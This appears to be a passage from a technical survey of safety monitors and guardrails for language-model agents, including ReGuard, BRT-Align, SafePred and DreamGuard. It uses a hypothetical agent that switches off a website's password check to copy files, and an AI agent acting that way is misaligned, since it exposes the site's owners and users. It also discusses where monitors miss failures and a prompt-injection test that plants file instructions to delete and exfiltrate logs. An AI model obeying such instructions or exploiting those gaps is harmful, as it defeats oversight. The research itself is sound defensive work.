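*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) uses the adversary from gameplay filters in a learned world model, so the designer does not need a physics simulator. The adversary alters the predicted next latent state, and the safety critic learns which actions remain safe despite these changes. A rollout ends when it reaches a state too unlike the training data, which prevents the adversary from exploiting futures that the model cannot predict. As with gameplay filters, the adversary is a trained network and may miss the worst disturbance.

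## Can safety values guide recovery in language-model agents?

A language-model agent acts by writing text that other software carries out, such as a click, a command or a steering instruction. Developers often protect it with a guardrail, a program that checks each output and blocks it if it looks harmful. But blocking is safe only when the agent can safely do nothing. For example, if an agent has switched off a website's password check to copy some files and the guardrail blocks its next command, the site stays open to everyone until a person notices. A person has even less time to intervene when an agent is steering a car toward an obstacle.

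*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) builds a guardrail called ReGuard that works like a robot's safety filter. A monitor estimates whether the proposed action will lead to a failure later, and a recovery policy takes over if the monitor predicts one.

### Safety values for words

ReGuard is a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, that Pandya and colleagues trained further in simulators. Its input is a text description of the situation, for example that an obstacle is 26 m away and 34 degrees to the left. Failure depends on outcomes, not on the wording of the agent's output. In driving, the margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. In online shopping, it is the budget minus the total in the cart.

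A language model scores every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Pandya and colleagues use the discounted safety margin equation to turn these scores into safety values. When the agent answers a multiple-choice question, one token is a complete action. A longer answer affects the world only after its last token, so they apply the discount of 0.99 once per answer instead of once per token.

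The model has about 128,000 tokens to choose from, and most of them would produce gibberish. Developers usually prevent this by penalising departures from the original model's scores. That penalty would shift the safety values, so zero would no longer separate safe actions from unsafe ones. Pandya and colleagues instead limit the choice to the most likely tokens, which together account for 90% of the original model's probability.

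For full sentences, they also blend the two sets of scores:

score = original model's score + β × safety value

ReGuard then draws each token with probability proportional to e^score. It sets β to 38 because the original scores are typically 20 to 30, while the safety values are around 1 or less. Suppose "straight" has an original score of 25 and a safety value of −0.05, and "left" has 23 and +0.05. The original model would choose "straight" about seven times as often as "left". After blending, the scores are 23.1 and 24.9, and "left" is about six times as likely. The unsafe word, "straight", still has a one in seven chance, so blending favours safe text but doesn't rule out unsafe text.

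### Driving from a text description

In the main test, a simulated car moves at a constant 10 m/s, and every half second the language model chooses left, straight or right. The car has no brakes, so the model cannot keep it safe by refusing to answer.

| What steers the car | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail with access to the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| One-step training, labels from that guardrail | 81.9% | 16.2% |
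| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| One-step training, labels from a language model | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard performed almost as well as the guardrail that received the car's exact position and heading, but learning from text took 66 hours on one graphics processor instead of one hour. The second row shows that feedback on single actions can teach a policy to recover if the feedback already accounts for long-term consequences. That feedback was much worse without the true state.

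The comparison with GPT-5 and GPT-4o is weak evidence about current models. Both are old, GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and neither was trained on the task as ReGuard was. One of the monitoring results for GPT-4o is also implausible. GPT-4o reportedly misjudged every safe action and 99% of unsafe ones, so reversing its answers would give an almost perfect monitor.

Pandya and colleagues checked ReGuard's monitor by comparing its rating of each proposed action with what happened when ReGuard's recovery policy then took control of the car. The monitor had rated the action safe in 99% of the cases where recovery succeeded, but also in 44% of the cases where recovery failed.

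Pandya and colleagues conclude that the monitor overestimates how well the recovery policy performs. The margin equation assumes that the policy takes the best action at every later step, but the trained policy does not always do so. A designer could raise the threshold for approval, or train the critic on the recovery policy's actual results, as the dead-end avoidance method does.

### A monitor that looks one step ahead

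Pandya and colleagues also trained a version of LlamaGuard, a widely used guardrail model, to predict whether the next action would cause an immediate crash. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the simulation whenever it predicted a crash, and it did not help more cars reach the goal.

Adding a recovery policy hardly improved the success rate, even with the policy from the second row of the table, which reached the goal 81.9% of the time on its own. The monitor triggered the recovery policy too late, just as the one-step check reacted too late for the car approaching a wall. In this test, a car heading for the centre of an obstacle has to start turning about 8.4 m before the obstacle's edge, but the monitor raises an alarm only when the next 5 m step would hit the obstacle.

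ReGuard trains its monitor and recovery policy together, so the monitor raises the alarm while recovery is still possible. A single trained ReGuard protected three language models of different sizes and gave each the highest success rate of any guardrail Pandya and colleagues tested.

### Advice and shopping

In a third test, ReGuard could only advise the driver, which was played by another language model. An "urgent" driver did the opposite of what ReGuard advised unless the advice sounded especially urgent. The table shows how often the car reached the goal.

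| When the driver got advice | Driver | Comparison | ReGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every step | Ordinary | 82.4% | 84.9% |
| At every step | Urgent | 42.9% | 53.3% |
| Only after an alarm | Ordinary | 44.9% | 64.2% |
| Only after an alarm | Urgent | 26.4% | 41.6% |

The baseline in the first two rows is advice from the original Llama model, and in the last two it is a driver without advice. The prompt gave ReGuard the correct manoeuvre, taken from the guardrail with access to the true state, so the test measures how well its advice persuades the driver, not whether it can work out what to do. With an ordinary driver, the safety training added only 2.5 percentage points to what the original model achieved when given the same manoeuvre. The safety margin used in training depends only on where the car goes, so training does not discourage exaggerated warnings.

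In the shopping test, the agent could remove at most five items before checkout, and the total had to be under $50. Stopping early could leave the cart over budget. The test used only eight starting carts. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven (87.5%), and three smaller Llama models succeeded with four or five (50% to 62.5%). Removing the five most expensive items leaves the lowest possible total, so a short program would solve every cart that can be solved.

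### Steering text before it becomes offensive

*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) applies safety values inside the language model that writes the text. Its method, BRT-Align, takes the internal representation z of the latest token from the model's 20th layer. A classifier gives the probability that the text so far is offensive, and the safety margin is 0.5 minus that probability. The critic learns from the discounted safety margin equation, but without the maximum over actions, because the model always continues with its most likely token. A negative value therefore means that the text will become offensive without intervention, but intervention may still prevent this.

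When the value falls below a threshold, BRT-Align samples small changes to z and keeps the one with the highest value. This alters how the model continues without retraining it. But the critic was trained on unaltered text, so the search may find changes whose value the critic overestimates.

With Llama 2, the monitor recognised 98% of the texts that ended up offensive and 75% of the harmless ones. If 14% of texts are offensive, as in one of the test sets, about three in five alarms are false. The warning came 7 to 10 tokens early on average, which is enough to stop a sentence before an insult. A simpler version, which trained the critic only on how each text ended, raised fewer false alarms but gave its warnings later.

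Among prompts that normally led to offensive text, steering made 54% to 85% of the responses inoffensive, depending on which of five models wrote them. Two earlier methods achieved 12% to 48%. The same classifier was used to define failure in training and to judge the results, so the critic may partly have learned to satisfy the classifier. Some steered text was also strange, such as a Llama 2 response that asked readers to put themselves in the shoes of a snowstorm. The classifier was trained on tweets, so it may also miss dangerous instructions in polite language.

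### Predicting the consequences of a command

Like Recovery RL's model-free version, ReGuard and BRT-Align choose actions using a learned value, without predicting future states. Several guardrails from 2026 add such predictions for agents that use computers.

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model as the world model and has no critic that learns from outcomes. Before the agent acts, the model describes the next screen and the action's likely long-term consequences in words, then lists any safety rules the action would break. For example, upgrading a computer's main Python installation may fix the current project but break other software that depends on the old version. If the resulting risk score is too high, the agent receives an explanation and revises its action and its plan.

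On OS-Harm, a set of computer tasks, SafePred raised a GPT-4o agent's compliance with safety rules from 87% to 99% and its task success from 22% to 35%. The benefit is less clear on tasks with long-term risks. The paper reports 35% success on these tasks too, but that figure does not fit its other results. The percentages imply 100 tasks, 44 of them with long-term risks. Subtracting the successes on the other 56 from the total leaves 11 successes on these 44 (25%), compared with 10 without a guardrail. The agent complied with the safety rules on all 44, up from 41.

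*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is closer to a robot's safety critic. It trains a small world model on recorded agent runs. The model compresses the run so far, predicts the state after the proposed action, and estimates both the immediate danger and the risk that is building up. Risk can build up when, for example, an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a shared folder and then creates a public link. Each step looks routine, but together they leak the file.

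For a hazard n steps after the current one, the training target for the second risk is

e^(−(n − 1)/ρ)

where ρ sets how quickly the target falls with distance. This is a discounted risk with γ = e^(−1/ρ), but it comes from labelled recordings instead of a Bellman equation. It therefore describes what the recorded agents went on to do and does not show whether a better agent could have recovered.

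On SafetyDrift, a benchmark for gradually increasing risk, DreamGuard detected 96.3% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms on 3.7% of safe ones. These percentages are consistent with a test set of only 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs. SafePred detected 37.0% of unsafe runs and took 7.7 seconds per check, compared with 0.03 seconds for DreamGuard. However, DreamGuard had trained on other runs from the same benchmark. Predicting the next state improved DreamGuard's risk estimate, since removing that prediction raised false alarms from 9.8% to 25.4% on a second benchmark. But DreamGuard can only pause or block an action, and Lin and colleagues leave safe replacement actions to future work.

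Other systems use similar predictions. *SafeMCP* (2026) trains a language model to predict the next state and remove risky tools. *JANUS* (2026) generates a summary of the future and uses it to judge safety, and *SeerGuard* (2026) checks the predicted consequences of actions on a phone.

### When stopping is safe

Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, make the opposite assumption to Pandya and colleagues: an agent can always stop safely and hand over to a person. This lets them offer a guarantee. An engineer describes the situation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has permission to write files. Logs of past runs then give the probability of each outcome of an action, with a margin of error. From these, the method calculates the highest possible risk of irreversible harm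 within T steps:

V_k(s) = max over allowed actions of the highest plausible average of V_{k−1}(s′)

Here k is the number of steps left. Harmful states have a value of 1, and stopping has a value of 0. Taking the maximum covers the case where the agent always chooses the most dangerous allowed action, so the limit holds for any language model used with the filter. The filter forbids actions until the risk from the starting state is low enough. If there is too little data on an action, the method assumes its worst possible outcome.

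In a simulated file system, some agents encountered hidden instructions in a file to delete logs and email them out. Six language-model agents and one scripted agent caused no harm in 1,050 episodes run with a filter that could block their actions. The filter also let an agent try again after a blocked action. One small model's success rate rose from 3% to 39% because, when the filter blocked a premature command, the model went back and got the confirmation it had skipped.

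The guarantee holds only if the facts capture everything in the history that affects what happens next and the engineer lists every possible outcome. It would not cover the agent that switched off the password check, because stopping with the check off is unsafe.

| System | Use of a model when choosing an action | Assumption about later actions | Response to danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReGuard | None | The best possible | A recovery policy acts |
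| BRT-Align | None | The model's usual continuation | Changes the internal state |
| SafePred | Predicts consequences in words | None stated | The agent revises its action and plan |
| DreamGuard | Predicts one step | Similar to the recorded runs | Pauses or blocks |
| Baheri and Wei | None, since the values are calculated in advance | The most dangerous allowed | Blocks, then stops if necessary |

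Unlike Recovery RL's planner, none of these five systems searches through multi-step recoveries. SafePred comes closest because it revises the agent's plan, but a language model writes the new plan without simulating it step by step.

### Whether the predictions make agents safer

A world model can describe a plausible web page but leave out the detail that makes an action unsafe. *Beyond Plausible Prediction* (2026) introduces a benchmark for this problem. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents benefit from such predictions, using four models from 2026. Each agent worked without predictions, with predictions it could request, or with a guardrail that blocked actions predicted to be unsafe.

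On office-style computer tasks, the blocking guardrail raised all four agents' safety scores by 3 to 10 points out of 100 but used about six times as many tokens. On household tasks, the share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe rose from 20% to 33% for one agent but fell for the other three, sometimes substantially. Optional predictions had little consistent effect, partly because the agents often did not request them. In a separate test on recorded runs, several world models missed many more risks when they had to predict beyond the next action.

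Zhao and colleagues then altered the predictions. Replacing the explanations with irrelevant text raised one agent's safety score by another 3.5 points but lowered its task completion score by 10.5. Reversing the predictions gave a safety score of 90.1 and a completion score of 13.7. An agent that gets little done has few chances to break a rule, so a higher safety score does not show that the predictions were useful.

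They also replaced the predictions with the real result of trying each action in a copy of the environment. The safety score was 84.7, about the same as the 85.1 with ordinary predictions, and violations still occurred later in the runs. Even with perfect one-step predictions, an agent needs an estimate of what can happen afterwards. A safety critic could provide that estimate, but ReGuard's training method requires a simulator that reliably shows when an action has led to harm. Pandya and colleagues note that many kinds of agent work lack such a simulator.
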